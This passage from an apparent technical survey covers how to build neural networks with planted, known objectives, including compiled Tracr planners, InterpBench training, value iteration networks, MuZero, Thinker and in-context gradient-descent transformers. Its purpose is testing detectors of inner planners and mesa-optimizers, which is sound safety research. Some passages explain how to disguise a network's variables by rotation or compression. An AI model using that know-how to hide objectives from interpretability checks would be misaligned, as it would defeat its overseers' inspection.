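where $f$ and $h_i$ are the output and the layer-$i$ activations of the original network, and $\hat f_W$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are those of the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed network to match the original at every layer as well as in its final answer.

For a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, the compression shrank the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, the variables that the program needs mostly had their own dimensions, and the compressed model no longer represented letters that the program ignores.

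For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they point in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled network gives every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number. They acknowledge that the compiler's annotations "no longer serve as the exact ground truth".

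The corridor planner could have the same problem, since it also gives each possible score its own dimension. After compression, it might store 0.9 and 0.729 as two points on a line. It would make the same moves and arguably still be the same planner, but the old record of where its variables are stored would be wrong. A detector that correctly found the line would be marked down against that record, so the experimenter would have to check every variable again after compressing.

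Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream as a gentler disguise when features would otherwise be too easy to read. The rotation mixes the dimensions so that no variable lines up with a single one. Since a Tracr network has no normalisation layers, the experimenter can undo the rotation exactly and keep the record. But rotation only hides the variables, without adding the clutter of a trained network. Compression does not fully solve this either, because, as *InterpBench* points out, components with all-zero weights remain all-zero after it.

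### Strict interchange intervention training

*InterpBench* trains new weights instead of disguising compiled ones. It uses strict interchange intervention training, which trains a fresh transformer to have the same internal causes and effects as the compiled network.

The new transformer starts with random weights and has up to four attention heads per layer, while a Tracr network usually has one or two. Each head of the reference is assigned to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP of that layer. The other heads have no part in the program. Training then draws pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and combines three penalties. The first two, described in the previous section, apply when a swap in an assigned part has a different effect than in the reference, and when a swap in an unassigned part has any effect. The third penalizes wrong answers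 when nothing is swapped.

If $y_b$ is the correct output for base input $b$ and $V^L$ is a part of the new network $M^L$ with no assigned variable, the penalty for unassigned parts, called the strict penalty, is

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big).$$

*InterpBench* illustrates the need for the strict penalty with a network that computes $3x + 2$, in which the one assigned node passes every test even though two unassigned nodes also help compute the answer. When *InterpBench* compared the methods, unassigned parts affected the output far less in networks trained with the strict penalty than in those trained without it. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

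The strict penalty constrains unassigned parts only on inputs used in training, so an unassigned head could be harmless in every training layout and then influence the move in the test. For this reason, an experimenter planting an objective should include layouts where green and the exit are apart in the training data, although a study of how goals generalise would deliberately leave those layouts out.

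Swapping the outputs of entire MLPs would also be too coarse for the corridor planner, because each later block gets everything it needs from the scores that the preceding MLP wrote. If training replaced all of those scores in a layout with green on the left with the scores from a layout with green on the right, the program would go right. But so would a network that had chosen the direction in its first layer and passed "green is on the right" to later layers without computing any scores.

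Swapping one cell at a time is a much stricter test. Suppose the experimenter replaces only cell 2's final score with its value from a layout with no green tile, which lowers it from 0.9 to 0. The program then predicts that an agent in cell 3 goes right, towards cell 4's score of 0.729, while agents in cells 2 and 4 still go left. A network that only passes a direction upwards would not be expected to behave this way unless it was trained to. *InterpBench* assigns variables to whole heads and MLPs, and leaves finer assignments, such as subspaces, to future work.

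The same technique can produce many versions of one planner. Sun and Toneva combine it with Tracr to train networks that all implement the same program. The networks have 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and 32 to 2,048 dimensions per token. An experimenter could use a set like this to check whether a detector recognises the planner itself or just one implementation of it.

### What InterpBench has measured

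*InterpBench* contains 86 transformers. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 come from TracrBench, a separate collection of RASP programs. The remaining transformer has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2.

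*InterpBench*'s networks resemble normally trained ones in two respects. Their weights have a distribution very similar to that of a network trained normally on the same task. *InterpBench* also ran a circuit discovery method on its own networks, Tracr's networks and normally trained ones, and removed the parts that the method rejected. The effect on the accuracy of normally trained networks was closer to the effect on *InterpBench*'s than to the effect on Tracr's.

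Circuit discovery methods try to find which parts of a network perform a given task. *InterpBench* tested five of them on its 16 main networks, scoring each by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which cuts connections one by one and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts ($p \approx 0.0004$). A random ACDC score was higher than a random subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly in its plain form, but a version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

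This could be partly a result of how *InterpBench* made its networks. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test perfectly. Subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching both rely on gradients. A detector for planners could fail on a planted network for the same reason and still work on an ordinary one. ACDC was not always the best method, since on one task all the others except plain attribution patching beat it.

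Planted circuits can reveal differences between detection methods that previously looked equally good, but the ranking depends somewhat on how the circuits were planted. A sensible approach is to run a detector on both a compiled planner and a trained copy of it, and to be suspicious if the results differ a lot. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. How far such results carry over to ordinary networks is a separate question.

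### Planners as test cases

No published benchmark seems to test whether a detector can find a compiled planner and read its planted goal. Tracr's example programs count tokens, sort numbers and check parentheses. ALTA's compute parity, add numbers and parse commands, and *InterpBench* consists mostly of similar small tasks. *WeightBench* (2026) tests how well language models can read, repair and write weights. The corridor planner is therefore only a design, although every part of it uses operations that Tracr supports.

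The closest work is Lehmann's *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), which gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games and had them write, without any training, the weights of networks that play new levels. This is known as weight-space programming, a term that MIT's computer science laboratory introduced in November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). One of Lehmann's network designs applies the same small block 128 times per move, so a language model can use it to spread information across the board, much as the corridor planner spreads value from cell to cell.

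Lehmann then checked whether five of the best networks worked according to the models' descriptions. For each component named in a description, Lehmann wrote down the expected effect of removing it, then removed it. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were right. According to its description, one network used some channels for a flood fill, a procedure that marks everything reachable from a starting point. Setting those channels to zero cut the network's success rate on new levels from 97% to 0%.

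That is good evidence that the network needs those channels, and it comes with a written description to check a detector's answer against. It doesn't establish that the network compares futures, since a flood fill can also just identify which squares belong to one object. Lehmann was studying whether written weights offer anything that ordinary programs don't, and the games had no planted objective that differed from winning.

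Weights written by language models are also as easy to recognize as compiled ones. When the four strongest models designed their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Further training might make the weights look more natural, but it destroyed the networks' performance in Lehmann's experiments. Random noise of one ten-millionth of the typical weight size lowered the average success rate of 18 written networks from 51% to 31%. By the first checkpoint of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the average had fallen to 4%. When asked, some models could write weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to those weights was also 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of the networks' success. An experimenter who wants a planner with natural-looking weights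 will probably do better to train a new network to match the written one, as *InterpBench* does, than to continue training the written one.

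## Building agents around an explicit planning module

An experimenter can also build the steps of a planning algorithm into a network's architecture and train the weights. The network then has to run those steps every time it chooses a move. But it can ignore the result, and training may determine what the planner treats as reward, so the experimenter still has to check the record.

### The value iteration network

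*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced an architecture that runs value iteration on a map of the task. The compiled corridor planner is based on the same method.

1. A small network turns the image of the maze into a reward map $\bar R$, with one number per square.
2. A convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights $W$ at every square, combines the rewards and current values of nearby squares. It has one output channel per action, and its weights act as the transition model because they determine which neighbour's value each action collects.
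3. Each square takes the maximum over its actions as its new value. Steps 2 and 3 repeat $K$ times.
4. The network looks up the action scores for the agent's own square, and a final layer turns them into a move.

With separate weights for rewards and values, one sweep is

$$\bar Q_a(x) = \sum_{d} \big[\, W^R_{a,d}\, \bar R(x-d) + W^V_{a,d}\, \bar V(x-d) \,\big], \qquad \bar V(x) = \max_a \bar Q_a(x),$$

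where $x$ is a square and $d$ runs over the offsets to its neighbours. Gradient descent can train every part from the final moves alone. Tamar and colleagues mostly used demonstrations of shortest paths, and chose $K$ in proportion to the size of the maze so that value could spread from the goal to every square.

On new mazes of 28 by 28 squares, the network with a planning module reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two ordinary convolutional networks. On mazes of 8 by 8 squares, all three succeeded more than 97% of the time, so small mazes barely distinguish networks that have a planning module from those that don't. One of the convolutional networks made fewer wrong moves than the planner on the large mazes (9% against 11%), but its mistakes more often kept it from reaching the goal. Experimenters who match a control network to a planner should therefore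 compare complete episodes as well as single moves.

### Later planners built on value iteration

The transition weights are the same at every square, so the network cannot represent that a move into an obstacle fails. It still learned to plan around obstacles, because training encoded them in the reward map instead of the world model, where they belong. The reward map became very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

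*Partially Observable Planning and Learning for Systems with Non-Uniform Dynamics* (Collins and Kurniawati, 2019) presents TransNet, which gives each kind of square its own transition weights. In a maze, the kind can depend on which of the four neighbouring squares are walls. This should let a planner keep walls out of the reward map, but Collins and Kurniawati measured the agents' performance, not the contents of their reward maps. TransNet extends QMDP-Net, a planner for agents that see only part of their surroundings. QMDP-Net learns what Collins and Kurniawati call an "incorrect but useful" model of the environment.

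Other designs learn a model of their environment instead of being given a map. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) describe a family of such designs, including TreeQN and ATreeC, that learns a transition model, builds a small tree of possible futures and predicts a reward and value for each. They argue that these single numbers are a bottleneck, because an error in one of them spreads through the plan. Their own network, XLVIN, instead passes long vectors through a component that they first trained to imitate value iteration on random graphs and then froze. After only ten recorded episodes of a pole-balancing task, XLVIN scored 199.2 on average and ATreeC scored 117.1.

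The bottleneck is useful for planting an objective because an experimenter can read a single reward number, compare it with the record and replace it. XLVIN's vectors have no obvious place to do this. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) is also a difficult case because it represents the value function with a finite set of neural networks that it trains during planning.

### MuZero and Thinker

MuZero plans with a handwritten search over a model that it has learned. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its parts. One function encodes the current situation as a vector $z$. Another takes a vector and an action and predicts the next vector and the reward. A third predicts the value of a vector and a policy prior $\pi$, which is a first guess at good actions. The search then explores a tree of imagined actions, each time trying the action with the highest

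$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated return so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. When the search stops going deeper, it uses the predicted value in place of the rest of the future. The agent favours the action that the search tried most often.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training compares MuZero's predicted rewards, values and policies with targets, but not its predicted state vectors. MuZero may therefore have no readable representation of its environment to check a detector's answer against. Its search is also code outside the trained weights. A detector that examines only the network could find a world model, a value function and a policy, but not the search, so experimenters should record whether the code counts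 as part of the system under test.

The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to search. Before every real move, it takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model. At each one, it picks an action to try and decides whether to go back to the present situation. It sees summaries of what it has tried, such as the average and best predicted return for each first move. Only real moves earn reward. The agent could in principle learn a textbook search or ignore the model completely.

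On Sokoban, this agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. A MuZero-style search needed 1,280 simulated steps per move to match the agent. The agent tended to follow one plan for several steps and drop it if the imagined outcome was bad, such as a stuck box. An experimenter who uses Thinker can log every imagined plan exactly, but has to work out the search rule afterwards. The agent's real moves most often followed the plan with the highest predicted return, though the number of times it had tried each move also seemed to matter.

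### Planting an objective and swapping it

A value iteration network is the easiest of these to plant an objective in. For a maze with a green tile and an exit, the procedure could be:

1. Write a reward map with 1 on the green tile and 0 elsewhere, and fix it in place. If the input is a camera image, train the reward component to produce this map and then freeze it.
2. Put the walls in the transition model, using something like TransNet, and either fix the transitions or train them on recorded moves.
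3. Train the remaining layers on the best moves for reaching green, including layouts where green and the exit are apart.
4. Freeze the whole network, then replace the reward map with one that has 1 on the exit and 0 elsewhere.
5. Test the network on layouts where the best moves for green and the exit never overlap, and count how often it makes the best move for the exit.

If swapping the reward map makes the network head for the exit as reliably as one trained to do so from the start, its moves depend on the planner and the planner takes its goal from the reward map. Here the swap only checks the record of the planted goal, because the experimenter already knows where the network stores the reward. Researchers can also use this kind of swap, called retargeting, as a detector in networks where they don't know where the reward is stored.

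### How the known answer can fail

The policy may bypass the planner. In Tamar and colleagues' general design, the final layers receive the original input as well as the planner's scores, so they can learn a shortcut. Suppose the final layer of a corridor network goes left whenever

$$a\,(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}}) + b\,g > 0,$$

where $g$ is 1 if green is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Both terms always agree while the planted reward map is in place, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ gives perfect play. In the test layout, with green on the left and the exit on the right, swapping the reward map changes the gap between the two scores to −0.81 in cell 2, −0.171 in cell 3 and −0.19 in cell 4. After adding 0.5, only cell 2 comes out negative. The agent turns towards the exit there and keeps walking to green from the other two cells.

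Setting the planner's scores to zero exposes the shortcut, because this network would still reach green every time. In an agent like Thinker, the experimenter can cut the number of imaginary steps instead. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger found that more imaginary steps at test time improved the solve rate, and that agents learned much worse when random actions replaced the ones they imagined. In MuZero, the equivalent test is to let the policy prior act alone. Each trained agent needs its own test, because the benefit of search varies. He, Moerland and colleagues cite an earlier study in which searching at test time added little in most tasks, but they found that it helped substantially throughout training in their own three tasks.

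Removing the shortcut altogether is safer. In Tamar and colleagues' maze experiments, the final layer received only the scores for the agent's square. XLVIN's final layer also receives the situation as it was before planning, which already contains much of the answer. A linear readout predicted the optimal values with an $R^2$ of about 0.85 before the planner ran and close to 1 afterwards (1 is a perfect fit).

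The learned reward map can also differ from the true reward whenever the experimenter trains it along with the rest of the network, as the obstacle penalties show. To check for this, the experimenter can read out the map for many layouts, give each one to an exact planner that uses the network's own transitions, and compare the resulting moves with the best moves for the planted objective.

The same mismatch can make a swap misleading. In an ordinary value iteration network, replacing the reward map with one that has 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere would also delete the walls. The agent would walk straight at them, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it wasn't using its planner. If the walls are in the reward map, the swap should move only the peak that marks the goal.

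Finally, other components may carry part of the objective. MuZero scores an imagined plan by the predicted rewards along it plus the predicted value at the end. If green is ten steps away and the search looks five steps ahead, green affects the plan's score only through the value function, and changing the reward predictor has no effect. The policy prior can also preserve the old objective. If it gives the way to green a probability of 0.99 and the way to the exit 0.01, the search's initial bonus for trying the exit is 99 times smaller than its bonus for trying green. The experimenter should replace the reward predictor, the value function and the prior one at a time, and then all together. If only the joint replacement redirects the agent, the record must list all three as storing the objective.

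In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues ran a related test that changes the reward in the environment instead of inside the network. An agent first learns a task in which one end state gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The reward of 4 then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area beside that end state, unable to leave the area. An agent that plans with a good model should then head for the other end state from almost everywhere. The LoCA regret measures how much more training an agent needs before it does this, in training steps weighted by how often it still fails.

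In a simple grid world, a full value iteration planner had a regret of 0, a planner that updated only the value of its current state had a regret of about 1,720, and Sarsa, a learning method without a world model, had a regret of about 14,920. On a task where a cart must climb a hill, MuZero's lowest regret was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa when the objective changed, but it seems to have retained part of the old objective.

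Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think an outdated value function is partly responsible, since MuZero updates values only along the paths it has visited. Two other agents with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed their version of the test. When DreamerV2 kept its old data, its reward model continued to overrate the devalued end state. When the researchers cleared the data, the reward model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is a reason to replace a reward component directly instead of retraining it on the new goal.

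A correct swap can still fail if the new goal requires unfamiliar behaviour. He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's model became less accurate as the policy it had to evaluate moved away from the one that had collected its training data. If an agent has only ever walked to green, its model may be inaccurate along the route to the exit. Training the world model on varied or random moves should help, and so should checking its predictions along the new route before attributing a failure to the planner.

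### Predicting actions from inner states

An explicit planning module also makes an agent unusually easy to interpret. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much an agent's internal computations help predict what it will do next. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, each for 25 million steps, then trained separate networks to predict the agents' behaviour. The baseline predictor saw only the current state and action, while another version also saw part of the agent's internal state.

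| Agent | Type | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planner, handwritten search | The imagined plan that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit planner, learned search | All imagined plans and their summaries |
| DRC | Implicit planner | Memory of a recurrent network |
| IMPALA | Non-planning | Last convolutional layer |

DRC has no separate world model or search, but it behaves in some ways like a planner. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a DRC network.

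A prediction counted as correct only if it got all five of the agent's next moves right. With 50,000 training examples, the predictor's accuracy for MuZero rose from 40% to 87% when it could see the plan, and the gain for Thinker was similar. For DRC and IMPALA, seeing the inner state improved accuracy only moderately. The predictors also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five moves. Plans helped with this too, but the inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because the tile had no effect on reward and the agents did not need to represent it. The explicit planners' world models had received extra training to reproduce the whole image, including the blue tile.

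Some of the gap therefore comes from the format of the plans. The predictor received MuZero's plan as a sequence of imagined states, actions and rewards, already separated from the rest of the computation. DRC may hold an equally useful plan in a form that the predictor could not learn to decode from 50,000 examples. A detector tuned on explicit modules could learn to recognise MuZero's format and miss plans that are spread across a network's activations.

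The moderate gains for DRC and IMPALA also show how a detector might raise false alarms. If it counted any improvement in prediction as evidence of a plan, it would flag IMPALA, which Chung, Niekum and Krueger class as non-planning. They suggest that IMPALA's hidden layer may improve prediction simply because it describes the current state in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image.

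A predictor can be accurate without reading a plan. When the researchers ran copies of DRC and IMPALA inside an accurate learned world model and gave the simulated moves to the predictor, the predictor did better than it had with the explicit planners' plans. When they made the world models worse, for instance by shrinking them or adding random failures to the agent's moves, predictions from explicit plans generally lost less accuracy than those from simulation. These results come from one game and four training methods, so the size of the gap could differ elsewhere.

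Agents with explicit modules are still useful as easy positive cases, because a detector that misses the planner in a value iteration network is unlikely to find one in DRC. But the experimenter should give the detector raw activations without marking where the planning module begins, and report results for explicit and implicit planners separately.

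## Transformers that solve regression problems in context

A transformer can run an optimization whose objective is to fit the examples in its prompt. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the number 3, a transformer may answer 6, although its weights don't change while it processes the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent on their activations, and described such transformers as mesa-optimizers. If this is right, these networks are convenient for testing detectors because their inner objective is a short formula.

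### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the answer should have the form $y = Wx$. The least-squares loss and the change that one gradient step of size $\eta$ makes to $W$ are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

If $W$ starts at 0, the prediction for a new input $x$ after one step is

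$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It multiplies the new input by each example's input to get a score, then adds up the examples' answers, each multiplied by its score. The layer must leave out the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into proportions that add up to 1. Researchers call this linear attention.

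With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the scores are 3 and 6. The weighted sum is $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6 = 30$, and multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.1$ gives a prediction of 3.

A second layer has to continue from $W = 1$, but the network has no place to store $W$, so the construction changes the data instead. Each layer subtracts from each example's answer the amount its step adds to the prediction for that example. The first layer therefore turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer applies the same operation to these new pairs and gets $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$, which raises the prediction to 4.5.

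| Gradient steps | Weight | Leftover answers | Prediction at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1 | 4.5 |
| Optimum | 2.0 | 0, 0 | 6 |

For these examples and this step size, each further layer halves the remaining error.

When an experimenter writes these weights by hand, they can prove by algebra what each layer computes, as with a compiled program. The record can list the leftover answers and the prediction after every layer. But a single layer that starts from 0 is consistent with more than one objective. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) note in *MesaNet* that linear attention also follows from gradient descent on the energy function of a Hopfield network, an older memory model. In the example, that loss is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i W x_i$. Its gradient at $W = 0$ is −5, the same as for least squares, so the first step is identical.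 The second step would add another 1.0, compared with 0.5 for least squares, and the weight would keep growing past 2. An experimenter who wants a detector to recover the loss should therefore use at least two layers.

### Whether training finds the same weights

Researchers have to infer a trained network's objective from evidence. In a 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples and ten input dimensions. They compared the layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 problems.

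The trained layer and gradient descent had the same loss, but different algorithms can have the same loss, so the researchers compared them further. On 10,000 new problems, they measured how each model's prediction changes with its input, which for a linear model reveals the weights it has fitted to the prompt. The two sets of weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction. After a simple rescaling, the layer's parameters closely resembled those constructed to implement gradient descent, and averaging the two sets of parameters left the loss unchanged. The losses of the layer and gradient descent also rose together when the inputs were larger than in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row with a damping factor, its loss fell just as gradient descent's did.

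*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this result by proving that one linear attention layer implements a step of gradient descent when its weights minimize the training loss.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step by

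$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the examples' inputs. For a small $\gamma$, this shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the fit improves at a more even rate in all directions. For a five-layer network, GD++ needed ten tuned numbers, a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked without raising the loss.

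The Alignment Forum essay *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* accepts the result for one linear layer but not the extension to larger networks. It objects that GD++ has free parameters that the researchers could adjust until it fitted. It also notes that one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so a linear layer's ability to represent it is not very surprising. The objection about free parameters seems only partly right, because ten parameters are few compared with the network's weights, and GD++ tracked the network fairly well even on unfamiliar inputs.

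### Learning to optimize from next-token prediction

In those experiments, the training task was regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a vector, and in the simplest task the next item was the current one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network could not memorize the matrix and had to estimate it from the items so far.

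A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper linear networks, the researchers found a formula that reproduced the trained network's performance with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200. They had difficulty relating that formula exactly to their theory, so they used probes. The probes recovered the next item and a transformed input that the theoretical algorithm needs, both more accurately from one layer to the next.

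Standard transformers with softmax appeared to work in two stages. The first layer copied each item next to the one after it, creating the input-answer pairs that a regression needs. Later layers behaved almost linearly when the items had enough dimensions. Replacing one of these layers with a linear layer trained to imitate it hardly changed the loss. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as the error of seven steps of the theoretical algorithm did. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the network, which partly answers the essay's objection about free parameters.

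When given ordinary regression examples, these networks improved with more examples but did worse than they could have, because the first layer pairs every item with the next one. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 contains the intended pairs 1→2 and 2→4, but also 2→2 and 4→3. The least-squares fit to all four pairs has a weight of 1.04, so the prediction at 3 would be about 3.1 instead of 6. A detector that gave this network's objective as "fit every consecutive pair" would therefore be right, even if the objective had been mistakenly recorded as "fit the examples".

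### Disputes about softmax and language models

Softmax makes a single gradient step harder to represent. In the worked example, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the weighted average of the answers is 3.9. Doubling the new input to 6 raises the average only to about 4.0, while a linear model's prediction would double. In the 2022 experiments, softmax networks matched gradient descent less closely than linear ones did.

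Later theory narrows this gap in some settings. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that a trained softmax layer with two or more heads comes close to a corrected form of gradient descent. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that softmax attention approaches a normalized form of linear attention as prompts get longer. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may use kernel gradient descent, which compares examples using a nonlinear measure of similarity.

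Other experiments suggest that larger trained networks do not run a textbook algorithm. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a 10-dimensional subspace. Ordinary least squares works equally well in the other ten dimensions, but the transformers failed there. Even on inputs like those in training, their error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise found that a 12-layer transformer performed poorly when the answers differed from those in training, while gradient descent did not.

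These failures rule out a general least-squares solver. They may not rule out a learned gradient rule, since training does not optimize the step size for directions absent from the training data. But a report of "least squares" from a detector would be accurate for such a network only on its training distribution.

The inner objective doesn't determine the algorithm either. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), small transformers trained to output the least-squares answer mainly used a direct formula built on layer normalization, and a second mechanism improved the fit.

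The evidence that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent is weakest for language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, call the equivalence an open hypothesis. They note that language models do not train on rows of regression examples, and that the constructed weights contain the factor $1/N$, so they would have to change with the number of examples. At the size of LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the constructed key and query weights would be zero, far more than in the real model. This last argument is weak on its own, because a rotation like the one suggested for disguising Tracr networks would hide the zeros.

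Their argument about order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when they reordered eight examples. The Alignment Forum essay adds that language prompts pose a different problem. If a prompt lists the capitals of France and England before asking for Germany's, the examples mostly show what kind of answer is wanted, and the model has already learned the answer.

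### MesaNet

MesaNet avoids the question of which algorithm training finds, because its designers built the solver into the architecture. Each attention head in its "Mesa layer" forms inputs $k_i$ (keys) and answers $v_i$ (values) from the tokens so far, and fits a linear model to them. Leaving aside its gates for forgetting old tokens, the layer's output for a query $q$ is

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top + \Lambda\Big)^{-1} q,$$

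where $\Lambda$ penalizes large weights. For the worked example with $\Lambda = 0$, this is $(10/5) \times 3 = 6$, the optimum in a single layer. With $\Lambda = 1$, it is $(10/6) \times 3 = 5$.

The 2023 paper introduced an earlier version of this layer that was too slow to train at scale. The 2025 version solves each problem with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Language models with a billion parameters that used this version predicted text better than the other recurrent designs that von Oswald and colleagues tested, and on average about as well as a standard transformer. A model trained with 30 solver steps did equally well when each head could stop early, which reduced the average to about 9 steps.

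The experimenter knows that the model contains a solver but plants only part of its objective. Training determines what each head uses as inputs and answers, so the regression problems differ widely between heads and layers. A detector could correctly find an optimizer in every layer without showing what the whole model does. The objective also depends on the forgetting gates, which can make older examples count less. If the older example counts half as much, (1, 2) and (2, 4) still give a fitted weight of 2, because y = 2x fits both exactly. With (1, 2) and (2, 2), the fitted weight is 1.2 if both examples count equally and 1.11 if the older one counts half as much. As with the corridor layouts, the experimenter needs inputs for which the candidate objectives give different results.

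Von Oswald and colleagues also trained several other attention designs with the same surrounding architecture, data and number of parameters as MesaNet. These networks are useful for comparison, but they are not clean negative controls because many of them, including linear attention, amount to taking gradient steps on some loss.

### Prompts that contain rewards

Similar constructions exist for reinforcement learning. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) gives exact weights with which one linear attention layer performs an update of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. The prompt contains a record of recent moves and rewards, followed by the current value estimates, and the layer outputs new estimates. In the corridor, suppose the record shows one move from cell 2 into the green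 tile, and the estimate for that move is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.1. The paper gives a similar construction for actor-critic learning, which adjusts a policy as well as values.

They also trained layers to imitate these updates and proved that training converges to the intended weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. The trained layers recovered the predicted structure and improved policies in new environments. But ordinary code outside the layer uses the estimates to choose actions, so the layer contains a learning rule but no planner.

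*Transformers as Decision Makers* studies transformers that output actions and proves that they can approximate several established algorithms. One is UCB-VI, which estimates a world model from experience and plans in it with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. A network that does this is much closer to the planners in earlier sections than one that solves regression problems, but its goal comes from the prompt. It would head for green tiles or for exits, depending on which had produced the recorded rewards. A detector should therefore report its goal as "maximize the reward reported in the prompt". To plant a preference for green, the experimenter would have to put the reward in the weights.

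### Which detectors this case can test

Someone worried about mesa-optimizers could object that fitting a line is not the kind of optimization that matters. A regression network has no preferences about the state of the world and does not choose between actions. Its inner objective, a small prediction error, is also nearly the same as its base objective, which leaves little room for a conflict like the one between green and the exit. It is also debatable whether the basic construction meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it computes the gradient of a loss without computing the loss itself or comparing candidate weights. The objection seems right about goals. The closest parallel to a conflict between objectives is the mistaken pairs in the next-token experiments, where an objective that suited training persisted in cases where it gave bad answers.

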